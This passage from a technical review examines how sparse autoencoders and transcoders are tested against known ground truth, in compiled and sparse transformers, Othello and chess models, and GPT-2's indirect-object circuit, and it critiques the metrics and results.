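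*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) includes a test on four such networks, using SAE latents to identify which query, key and value parts of the attention heads belong to the circuit, the set of parts that carry out the task. The method separated these parts from the others perfectly on all four. But a part counted as belonging to the circuit if it wrote anything substantial to the network's activations, which is easy to detect when the other parts write almost nothing. The test also did not check whether any latent matched a variable in the program.

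### InterpBench

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks with known circuits but more realistic weights. They trained 85 transformers to carry out compiled programs and one to carry out a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification.

The training method uses interchange interventions, which replace one part's activation with the activation it would have on a different input. Suppose a program adds two numbers and doubles the sum. On the inputs 1 and 2, the sum is 3 and the output is 6. On the inputs 4 and 5, the sum is 9. If the program runs on 1 and 2 but the sum is replaced with 9, the output should be 18.

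Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a part of the transformer, such as an attention head. They then train the transformer so that swapping the activation of that part has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the program. Parts without an assigned step could still perform some of the computation, so they add a strictness loss, which penalises any change in the output when they swap the activation of an unassigned part. They call this method strict interchange intervention training.

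They trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation example. But setting the activations of unassigned parts to zero sometimes changed the output. This may be because an unassigned part can add the same constant on every input. Swapping its activation between inputs would then have no effect, but setting it to zero would change the output.

InterpBench specifies which heads and MLP layers do each job, but not which directions they use. It is therefore mainly suited to testing circuit discovery, which means finding the parts and connections that matter for a task. Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit discovery methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than all but one of the others. Earlier comparisons on fewer tasks had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and one of the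 methods it outperformed here.

Part of ACDC's advantage may come from how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked, and some of the weaker methods rely on gradients. The small gradients also complicate their description of InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on the benchmark would also fail on large language models. A method could fail on InterpBench because of the small gradients but work on an ordinary model.

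They did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. They suggest that future versions could give each network several tasks and assign program steps to directions instead of whole heads, which would make it possible to grade SAEs.

### The Sparse Transformer

In a second study led by Korznikov, the researchers built a language model whose own neurons could serve as the answer key. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each position:

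MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Each neuron has a key, the row of V_in that determines when it fires, and a value, the column of V_out that it adds to the output. The output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, each scaled by a known positive amount. This is the structure an SAE assumes, but here the vectors come from training on text rather than being randomly generated.

Korznikov and colleagues used the middle layer to compare an SAE with a transcoder. The SAE received the layer's output and reconstructed it. The transcoder has the same design, but received the layer's input and had to predict the output. Both had 8,192 latents and kept eight active, so either could have learned the true value vectors. The researchers found the closest latent for each neuron and averaged the cosines:

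| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine with the true values | 0.465 | 0.709 |

By a rough estimate, random directions would have an average cosine of about 0.24. The SAE's score is what it would get if it had found 30% of the neurons exactly and matched the rest only by chance. For the transcoder, the equivalent figure is about 62%. Either average could also come from mostly mediocre matches.

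The SAE scores low because it again reconstructs well but finds poor directions. The layer has 32 neurons per dimension, the same ratio as the earlier test with 3,200 planted features. In that test, the TopK SAE missed many more features when their frequencies varied widely. The Sparse Transformer's neurons also fire at very different rates, which may partly explain the low score.

The transcoder's advantage also held with 4 or 16 active latents, and with BatchTopK or Matryoshka designs. The paper concludes that imitating a computation recovers its parts better than reconstructing its output does. It also argues that the advantage did not come only from the transcoder having the same form as the layer, since the transcoder still did better when its rule for choosing active latents differed from the layer's.

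That does not fully remove the transcoder's advantage. In every version, the transcoder received the activations that determine which neurons fire, and its encoder could learn the neurons' keys directly. The SAE had to infer which neurons had fired from their overlapping outputs. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows whether the true features follow such a simple firing rule, so the transcoder's lead could be smaller there.

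### Whether the neurons count as ground truth

Korznikov and colleagues call the neurons an "operational ground truth", partly because the layer's output is, by construction, a sum of the neurons' value vectors. A method that claims to find the units that produced the output can therefore fairly be graded against the neurons.

The other reason is that the neurons seem to represent single, understandable properties. In a test of this, a language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on other texts. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a normal model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

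This is good evidence that the neurons are easier to understand than ordinary ones, but not that each represents exactly one feature. For example, the researchers describe one neuron as firing on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. Its strongest activations fit this description, but it also fires weakly on words such as "that" and "in".

The limit of eight active neurons could also cause absorption in the model itself. For example, a "golden retriever" neuron might also represent "dog", so that the model needs one active neuron instead of two. An SAE that separated the two properties would then score lower than one that copied the merged neuron.

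The neurons are therefore ground truth for how the MLP layer produces its output, but not necessarily for which properties of the text the model represents. They are also not ground truth for the activations passed between layers, which combine the outputs of attention heads and several MLP layers. SAEs are often applied to these activations.

The model allows tests of whether a decomposition's parts do the right job. Korznikov and colleagues looked for small sets of neurons that could reproduce a prediction with all other neurons switched off. For 15 of 16 prompts, they found a set of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median size was 12. They did not check whether SAE or transcoder latents could replace the neurons in these circuits. That check would test the decompositions on their function as well as their directions.

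## Chess and Othello models with a known board

The Sparse Transformer's neurons provide ground truth only for a network with an unusual kind of layer. Board games allow a similar test on ordinary GPT models, because a program can compute the true position of the pieces after every move.

### A model that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player must know the current colour of every disc to know which moves are legal, and a list of past moves does not show those colours directly.

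In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, and its only input is a list of squares such as "D3, E3". Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

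Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. If so, there would be no reason to expect an SAE to find the board, because SAEs represent features as directions.

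### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white.

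The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t is +1. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this product, but a linear probe can only add m and t, so it cannot recover the colour even if the network stores both values perfectly.

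The wrong labels would also spoil the grading of an SAE, because a crude latent could outscore one that matches the network's own representation. Suppose that D3 holds black and white discs equally often, and that Black is to move half the time, regardless of which disc is on D3. A latent that fires exactly when D3 is "mine", as the network represents it, has a precision and a recall of 0.5 as a detector of "D3 is black", so its F1 score is 0.5. A cruder latent that fires whenever D3 is occupied has the same precision but perfect recall, so its F1 score is 0.67.

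Karvonen and colleagues found a similar case in chess. One latent fired for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was. It looks like a mixture of two features if one ignores whose turn it is. They suggest that it represents the opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of their back rank.

Nanda and colleagues described their finding as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The linear probes also did badly with the same unsuitable labels, which hinted that something was wrong. When a probe and an SAE both score poorly, that is therefore a reason to check the labels before blaming the SAE.

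### The two board games as a test for SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a test by training over 500 SAEs each on Othello-GPT and a chess model of the same size. The chess model learned from 16 million human games on Lichess, a chess website, written in the usual notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"). It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and were trained on activations after the sixth layer, where linear probes had decoded the board accurately.

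The main ground-truth properties are whether a given piece is on a given square, with 768 in chess and 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 in Othello. Chess also has a list of strategic properties, including pins, whether the player can capture the enemy queen, and which squares the opponent threatens. Othello has no such list because its model learned from random moves, which involve no strategy.

For chess, the researchers ignored pieces still on their starting squares. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so a latent that only tracks how far into the text a token is can predict much of the board. An SAE trained on the chess model's first layer, where the activations contain little information about the board, scored 0.01 for board reconstruction without the unmoved pieces and 0.52 with them.

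**Coverage** measures whether each property has a single latent that detects it. A latent zᵢ counts as on when its value exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. If G is the list of properties, then:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ over g in G of maxᵢ F1(latent i on at threshold t; property g)

The researchers tried ten values of the threshold t, from 0 to 0.9, and kept the best score, which usually came from a t of 0.2 or less. A coverage of 1 means every property has its own latent that detects it perfectly.

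**Board reconstruction** measures whether the latents jointly reveal the board. The researchers first used 1,000 games to label the latents. A latent received the label "knight on f3", for example, if a knight stood there on at least 95% of the positions where the latent was on. One latent could have many labels or none. On another 1,000 games, the researchers then predicted that a property was present whenever any latent with that label was on:

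reconstruction = average over test positions of F1(predicted properties; true properties)

The 95% rule keeps the method simple enough for a person to follow, but it does not limit how many latents can share a label or how small a part of the property each one detects.

### Results and the untrained baseline

The best scores for the positions of the pieces were:

| | SAE on an untrained GPT | SAE on the trained GPT | Linear probe |
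|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The first column of scores comes from a GPT with random weights. Its activations still depend on the moves, so an SAE can find some patterns in them, but the SAE reconstructs almost none of the board. Most of the SAEs' success on the trained models therefore reflects what those models learned. The probes show that the activations contain more information about the board than the SAEs captured. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix lists lower chess scores for the best SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, with no explanation of the difference.

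The Othello coverage scores appear to be too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the scoring code and found that it divides by 192 properties, three for each square, but leaves out the 64 that record whether a square is empty. The highest possible score is therefore 128/192, or 0.667. If the published figures were calculated this way, as Cao and colleagues imply, the trained model's 0.52 would be 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

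The untrained model's 0.27 corresponds to about 0.4 on that scale. Each player's discs cover a little over a quarter of the board on average over a game, so by a rough estimate, a latent that was always on would also score about 0.4. The baseline shows how much of the coverage score can be achieved without any information about the position.

This matters even more for the strategic properties, some of which are common or easy to guess from the stage of the game:

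| | Coverage, trained GPT | Coverage, untrained GPT | Linear probe, trained GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Player has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Player can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Some moves need extra notation | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Player has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

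The score of 0.96 for the queen is hardly better than the baseline, because queens tend to disappear as a game goes on. The latent for forks scores much lower but beats the baseline by much more. The score of 0.54 for giving check is close to worthless, because a latent that is always on would score 0.52 for any property present on 35% of positions.

The low score for pins may also be due to how the researchers defined the property. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that very precisely detected one kind of pin, where a move answers a diagonal check by creating a pin. Such a latent has low recall for "a piece is pinned" because that property includes every other kind of pin too. It is unclear whether the chess model has a single feature for all pins, since a linear probe scored only 0.67.

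### Why reconstruction is higher than coverage

The chess SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage but 0.85 for reconstruction. To see how this can happen, suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never fire without one. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 score is 0.18. Coverage uses the best single latent, so the knight contributes 0.18. But all ten latents pass the 95% rule, and one of them is on whenever the knight is on f3, so together they reconstruct the property perfectly.

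Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to latents that detect configurations such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3". A sparsity penalty encourages these latents for the same reason it encourages absorption. A chess position can contain 32 pieces, so an SAE with one latent per piece may need about 30 active latents, while one with latents for common configurations needs fewer. The chess model may also represent some configurations itself, in which case latents for them would be correct, but neither score can be used to distinguish between these explanations.

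A configuration latent can be precise for many properties at once. For example, a latent that recognised a popular opening would reveal the squares of several pieces, including in the test games, which have the same openings. A high reconstruction score therefore does not show that the SAE has separated the board into its pieces.

Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. For "player can give check", coverage was 0.54 but reconstruction was only 0.27, because few latents reached a precision of 95%. Cao and colleagues stress that the two scores measure different abilities. Coverage is more relevant for monitoring one property with one latent, while reconstruction is more useful for judging how much information about the board remains readable in the dictionary as a whole.

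### What the board scores add to reconstruction error

Karvonen and colleagues compared the board scores with two standard measures, L0 and loss recovered. Loss recovered measures how well the GPT still predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on these measures, but the larger ones had higher coverage and reconstruction. Part of this advantage may be automatic, because coverage uses only the best latent for each property. Still, the comparison shows that two SAEs with the same L0 and loss recovered can differ in how well they represent the board.

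They also used the scores to test a new training method, p-annealing. An ordinary L1 penalty adds up the latent values, so it cannot distinguish one latent with value 4 from two with value 2. p-annealing replaces the penalty with:

λ Σᵢ zᵢᵖ

The exponent p starts at 1, which gives the ordinary L1 penalty, and falls to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, the penalty is 1.32 for one latent with value 4 and 2.30 for two latents with value 2, so using only one latent gives a lower penalty. As p approaches zero, the penalty approaches a count of the active latents. Karvonen and colleagues started with a high p because training that starts with a low p tends to get stuck in poor solutions. They also adjusted λ as p fell to keep the overall strength of the penalty steady.

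SAEs trained with p-annealing had better coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is on and how large its value is, and need 50% more computation each time they run. In chess, Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than the p-annealed SAEs, a difference that coverage did not show.

SAEs usually trade a low L0 against accurate reconstruction, and the best board scores came from the region where allowing more active latents no longer improves accuracy much. Researchers already tended to prefer SAEs from this region, so the board scores agree with the older measures on this point.

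Karvonen and colleagues caution that the test may not generalise beyond chess and Othello. They also did not check whether SAEs with high scores are more useful for any practical task.

### Later tests on Othello models

Cao and colleagues used SAEs to detect illegal moves from changes in Othello-GPT's activations. They compared eight SAE designs and chose a common level of sparsity using the board scores, loss recovered and explained variance. The eight selected SAEs had L0 values between 184 and 260, yet their board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Karvonen and colleagues had released five of these SAEs, and the other three were new and had differently scaled inputs, so design may not be the only cause of this spread.

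The detector measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time using the original activations and 75% of the time using the latents of a Gated SAE. An SAE can therefore make information easier to use, but only some of the SAEs improved detection, and Cao and colleagues did not report whether those were the ones with higher board scores.

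Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, took each latent and looked for a rule about the game that predicted when it fired, rather than looking for the best latent for each property. The rules were decision trees, which combine yes-or-no facts about the board and past moves. A latent for "pawn on e4 and knight on f3" would get a low coverage score for either piece but could get a perfect score on this kind of test.

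Zhang trained SAEs and transcoders on an Othello model with a smaller, 6 × 6 board. In the first layer, a decision tree predicted 35.8% of SAE latents and 58.1% of transcoder latents with an F1 score above 0.99. In the last layer, the sixth, the figures were 6.8% and 1.8%. The model still predicted legal moves almost as well when the reconstructions replaced its activations. Zhang took this to mean that the lower figures reflect more complex representations in the later layers, not insufficient training.

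The tests on planted features weaken this inference because they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong latents. Zhang also compared single trees with random forests, which combine many trees, and concluded that the list of facts was too incomplete to describe 13 to 20% of latents.

According to Zhang, the SAEs in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) had latents for disc stability (whether the opponent can still flip a disc), which is not on the usual list of features. Such a latent tracks a real property of the game, but it would add little to coverage of the board.

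### Whether the model uses the board

A probe or an SAE can show that the board is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses the board to choose its moves. To test that, Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Measured against the altered board, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

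Nanda and colleagues obtained 0.10 errors with a simpler edit, which adds the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses information along these directions, and a reason to want an SAE to preserve it.

However, the model does not seem to use the board in the same way throughout a game. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, although one would expect the model to compute the board first. This held even when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct. They suggest that the model may have simpler rules for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. Their edits still worked late in the game, so the model probably also uses the board then. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu likewise found that Othello models use the linear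 board information only in certain layers and at certain stages of a game.

A model's output can also depend on more than the board. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on an Othello model trained on championship games. When two sequences of moves led to the same position, the model could accept a next move after one sequence and reject it after the other, even though the legal moves were the same.

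Even where the model uses the board, its features may not correspond to single squares. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" direction is nearly opposite to a signal that the first layer produces when someone plays on a square. The network may therefore represent "played" and treat "empty" as its absence. They also found a direction for discs flipped on the latest move. Subtracting it changed the predicted moves largely as expected, so the model appears to use this property too, although Karvonen and colleagues did not include it in the list they used to measure coverage.

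Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, questioned whether the usual directions are the basic units at all. Linear probes use 192 of them, one for each combination of a square with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states. The probe turns the activation into a matrix B, and its score for a given square and state is:

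score = rᵀBf

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state, and was about 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. The researchers could also recover the linear probes' directions from it. They suggest that the directions may be projections of a richer structure, in which the model combines separate representations of squares and states.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a probe with 64 numbers per square is flexible enough to imitate any set of linear probes. The accuracy with 52 numbers shows that the squares share some structure, but 52 is not much less than 64. Edits based on either kind of probe changed the model's moves as intended, so they do not show which description is closer to the model's own units.

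Editing individual latents tests more directly what an SAE has found. In six experiments, Zhang edited latents for past moves, the state of the board and combinations of facts, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. This confirms that some latents affect the model's moves, but six chosen cases cannot show how many of the thousands of others do.

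## Supervised dictionaries for indirect object identification

The Othello editing experiments covered only a few chosen latents. Researchers have tested control more systematically in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), where they can compare SAEs with a supervised dictionary built from labels.

### The task and its circuit

A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". John, the repeated name, is the subject (S). Mary, the name the model should predict, is the indirect object (IO).

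In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured the model's preference with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the IO name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the S name's, a difference that makes the IO name about 35 times as probable. Unlike a count of right answers, this measure can reveal parts of the model that shift the preference only slightly.

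To find those parts, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and recorded how much the logit difference changed. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backwards to the heads that feed into them. They found that 26 of the model's 144 heads do most of the work, mainly in three steps:

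- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has already appeared, and where.
- S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Other heads complicate this account, such as backup name movers, which copy the name only when the regular name movers are switched off. The circuit also failed Wang and colleagues' hardest tests, so it does not fully explain how the model does the task.

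### Building a dictionary from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took three attributes of the prompt from this circuit. They are the IO name, the S name, and Pos, which records whether the IO name comes first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"). The researchers then tried to write each activation a in the circuit as a sum of four vectors:

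a ≈ ā + u(IO = Mary) + u(S = John) + u(Pos = IO first)

Here ā is the average activation over all prompts. The other vectors come from simple averages:

u(attribute = v) = (average activation over prompts where the attribute is v) − ā

Makelov and colleagues call the result a mean feature dictionary and computed one for each location in the circuit from 20,000 prompts. Each dictionary has 434 vectors: one for each of the 216 names as IO, one for each name as S, and two for Pos. An attention head's queries, keys and values have only 64 dimensions each, so the dictionary vectors there must be in superposition.

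Adding an irrelevant attribute does little harm to a mean dictionary. If no linear probe can predict the attribute from the activations, the attribute's vectors shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

Correlated attributes are a bigger problem. Suppose one yes-or-no attribute adds +a or −a to the activation, and another adds +b or −b. Each is "yes" half the time, and the two agree on 80% of prompts. When the first is "yes", the second contributes 0.8b − 0.2b = 0.6b on average, so the mean vector for the first is a + 0.6b. Similarly, the mean vector for the second is b + 0.6a. On a prompt where both are "yes", the dictionary gives 1.6a + 1.6b instead of a + b.

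A least-squares dictionary avoids this double counting by choosing all the vectors together to minimize the average squared error. In this example, it recovers a and b exactly. Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares in general, but plain averages worked well for IOI because the prompts vary the three attributes independently.

### Checking the reference

A dictionary built from labels could still describe the prompts without matching anything the model uses. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested whether they could control the model by swapping one vector for another. To change the IO name from Mary to Alice, for instance, they computed:

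edited a = a − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = Alice)

For comparison, they ran the model on the same prompt with Alice in place of Mary and copied the activations into the original run. They counted how often the two interventions led to the same predicted word. They edited whole groups of heads at once, such as all the name movers, and agreement was always above 80%. For the S name, however, the model often gave the same answer without any edit, so high agreement there is weak evidence.

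The dictionary could have failed these checks. Describing each prompt by its first, second and third names seems as natural as using IO, S and Pos, but a dictionary built that way did not preserve the model's behaviour well.

Makelov and colleagues also used the supervised dictionary to study attention scores. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and the dictionary writes each of these as a sum of a few vectors, so the score can be split into contributions from pairs of vectors. Most contributions were close to zero, and most of the rest matched the known circuit. The exception was a new finding about L10H0, a name mover in layer 10. The IO name in its query reduced attention to that name, so this head relied on Pos to tell the two names apart.

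### Three tests for an SAE

Makelov and colleagues then used the supervised dictionary as a benchmark for SAEs. They designed most of their tests to work even if an SAE divides the activations into features other than IO, S and Pos.

**Sufficiency and necessity.** To test sufficiency, they replace the activations in a group of heads with the SAE's reconstructions â. If the logit difference stays close to normal, the reconstructions contain what the task needs. To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only what it missed, using ā + (a − â) as the new activation. If the SAE captured everything relevant, the model should now do as badly as it does when ā replaces the whole activation. The score is:

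necessity = 1 − |L_mean − L_removed| / |L_mean − L_normal|

Each L is an average logit difference. Suppose it is normally 3.3, falls to 0.5 when researchers replace the activation with its average, and falls to 1.2 when they remove the SAE's reconstruction. The score is then 1 − 0.7/2.8 = 0.75, which is below 1 because the part of the activation that the SAE missed still helps with the task.

The **sparse control** test uses two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as the IO name. The goal is to turn the first prompt's activation into the second's by changing at most k latents. The edit can remove latents active on the first prompt and add latents active on the second, using the values the SAE gave them. Checking every combination would take too long, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly makes the change that brings the activation closest to the target. The test then checks whether the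 edited model predicts the same word as it does with the second prompt's real activation.

The labels only determine which pairs of prompts to compare. The algorithm chooses latents by distance alone, without any information about what they mean, and can choose different latents for each pair.

Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed latents had contributed, because counting changes is not enough. An SAE could have one latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos. Changing the IO name would then take only one removal and one addition, but these two changes would replace the entire reconstruction.

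To assess interpretability, the researchers look for a description of the prompts on which each latent fires. The candidates include single values, such as "IO is Mary", and intersections, such as "IO is Mary and comes first". They also include unions of up to 10 names, or 30 for SAEs trained on web text, and a few other properties, such as a name's usual gender. The researchers assign each latent the description with the highest F1 score.

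Unions make it easier for a latent to score well. A latent that fired for ten unrelated names could have an F1 of 1, although a person would struggle to say what it represents. The researchers therefore added causal checks. They removed either the latents with high F1 scores or all the others, and measured the effect on the task. They also repeated the control test using the latents with the highest F1 scores for the attribute they wanted to change.

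The supervised dictionary passes the interpretability test automatically, since each of its vectors stands for one attribute value by definition.

### Control by trained SAEs

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on activations from IOI prompts, using a separate SAE for each location in the circuit. They trained others with 8,192 latents on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. As a baseline, they trained more SAEs on IOI prompts but froze the decoder directions at their random starting values.

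| Dictionary | Directions | Training data | Control of the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Averages from labels | IOI prompts | Over 80% agreement after swapping one vector |
| Task SAE | Learned | IOI prompts | Some control of Pos, and slight control of IO, with up to 6 latents |
| Frozen-decoder SAE | Random | IOI prompts | Much worse than the task SAE |
| Web-text SAE | Learned | OpenWebText | Often needed 32 or more latents |

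The task SAEs' reconstructions were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary's, but the model could still do much of the task with them. The web-text SAEs did worse still. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so these results may understate what SAEs can do.

Needing 32 latents is a poor result. On web text, most of these SAEs had between 2 and 12 latents active at once. If they used about as many on IOI prompts, 32 changes would be enough to remove every active latent and add every latent from the other prompt. The edits often discarded almost the whole reconstruction, which is consistent with replacing every latent. Some edits failed even with 32 changes.

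The task SAEs did much better than the frozen-decoder SAEs, so learning the directions helped. The frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as the web-text SAEs, but they were trained on different data and could devote all their latents to one kind of sentence, so this result does not show that the web-text SAEs' directions were no better than random. A fairer comparison would use frozen and ordinary SAEs trained on the same general text, as Korznikov and colleagues later did with Gemma and Llama models.

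### Interpretable latents without much control

The web-text SAEs did much better on interpretability. They contained many latents with high F1 scores, and the descriptions matched the known functions of the heads. For instance, duplicate token heads had latents for the repeated name, and name movers had latents for the IO name. Some descriptions also held outside the task. One latent that fired on prompts whose IO name began with E also fired on ordinary text just before words beginning with E.

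For the task SAEs, latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 accounted for much of the model's performance. Editing the latents with the highest F1 scores worked almost as well as editing those found by the search that ignored meaning. For the web-text SAEs, this again required editing many latents.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that both kinds of SAE represent names through small, overlapping groups. In one name mover, for example, a latent from the web-text SAE covered 23 names. If several such latents are active for "Mary", the combination can identify the name, and each latent can have a high F1 score for its own group. But changing "Mary" to "Alice" requires replacing several latents.

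A latent can also be a good predictor without affecting the answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a public web-text SAE for GPT-2 Small to look for latents associated with wrong answers on 300 IOI prompts. The strongest one fired almost only when the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object. But switching off the latent reduced the number of correct answers on those prompts from three to two. A classifier using the original activations predicted failure as well as one using the 100 best latents.

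The three attributes in the supervised dictionary do not include the object being given, such as "the keys". The logit difference might not reveal this object's effect either, because it compares only the logits of the two names. If the model continued "gave the keys to" with "the", it would fail the task, but the IO name could still have a higher logit than the S name.

### Feature occlusion

The supervised dictionary can also show which features an SAE has missed. In the queries of L10H0, removing either the IO name or the S name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the task SAEs found a latent for almost every IO name and for very few S names.

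Makelov and colleagues first checked whether their training settings were the cause. They tried up to 8,192 latents, 100,000 training prompts, 6,000 passes through the data, and sparsity weights that varied by a factor of 100. Even with a lenient F1 cut-off of 0.5, no SAE found latents for more than 22 of the 216 S names. They call this failure feature occlusion.

They noticed that the supervised vectors for IO names were slightly longer than those for S names. To test whether this mattered, they subtracted a fraction α of the IO vector from every activation:

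new a = a − α × u(IO = name)

They then trained SAEs on the new activations. As α rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer IO names and more S names. The S vectors had not changed, so the IO vectors must have been making the S names harder to find. The experiment required the supervised dictionary because the researchers needed to know which vectors to shrink.

A toy model gave a similar result. Makelov and colleagues drew two sets of random vectors, gave them the same average lengths as the IO and S vectors, and made each artificial activation by adding one vector from each set. The SAEs easily found the longer vectors but had more trouble with the shorter ones.

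However, this held for a strict F1 cut-off of 0.9, and the difference eventually disappeared as they lowered the cut-off, whereas in L10H0 the difference was large at 0.5. Vector length alone can therefore cause some occlusion, but the real activations may have another property that makes it worse.

An SAE can explain more of the activation by representing the longer vectors, even if the model also relies on the shorter ones. This is not absorption, because the IO and S names vary independently and neither is a special case of the other.

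### Feature over-splitting

Pos has only two values, so two latents could represent it, but the task SAEs split it into ten or more in L10H0's queries. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with the same Pos value, and these groups barely overlapped and had no clear meaning. The SAEs could have used those latents for the missing S names instead.

Makelov and colleagues considered whether the SAEs had simply memorised their training data. When they changed the data or the random starting point, the Pos latents were still more similar than chance would explain, so overfitting is unlikely to be the full explanation.

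They built a second toy model to see whether the SAE's loss could favour over-splitting. Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was either +μ or −μ, where μ is a fixed vector of length 2, plus random noise:

a = ±μ + noise

The noise had a variance of 1 in every dimension. The sign of μ plays the role of Pos and can be read correctly from more than 95% of the activations. With suitable sparsity weights, an SAE with only two latents learned the obvious solution, in which one latent points along μ and the other along −μ.

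The researchers then built an SAE with 1,000 latents by drawing its directions at random from a scaled-down version of the same data. Even without training, this SAE had a lower loss than the best two-latent solution at every sparsity weight they compared. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so more training examples would not have changed the result. SAEs trained with many latents also used many of them.

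The amount of noise helps explain this. An activation's squared length averages 104, of which μ contributes only 4. Two latents along μ and −μ leave almost all of the noise unexplained, while a large set of random directions can capture some of it. L10H0's queries are probably less noisy, since three supervised vectors approximate them well. The toy model therefore shows that over-splitting can lower the loss, but not why it happens in L10H0.

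### Whether IO, S and Pos are the right attributes

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the attributes themselves and that the model might use different ones, a risk they compare to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". For example, the model might represent "Mary" as a vector shared by all female names plus a smaller vector specific to Mary.

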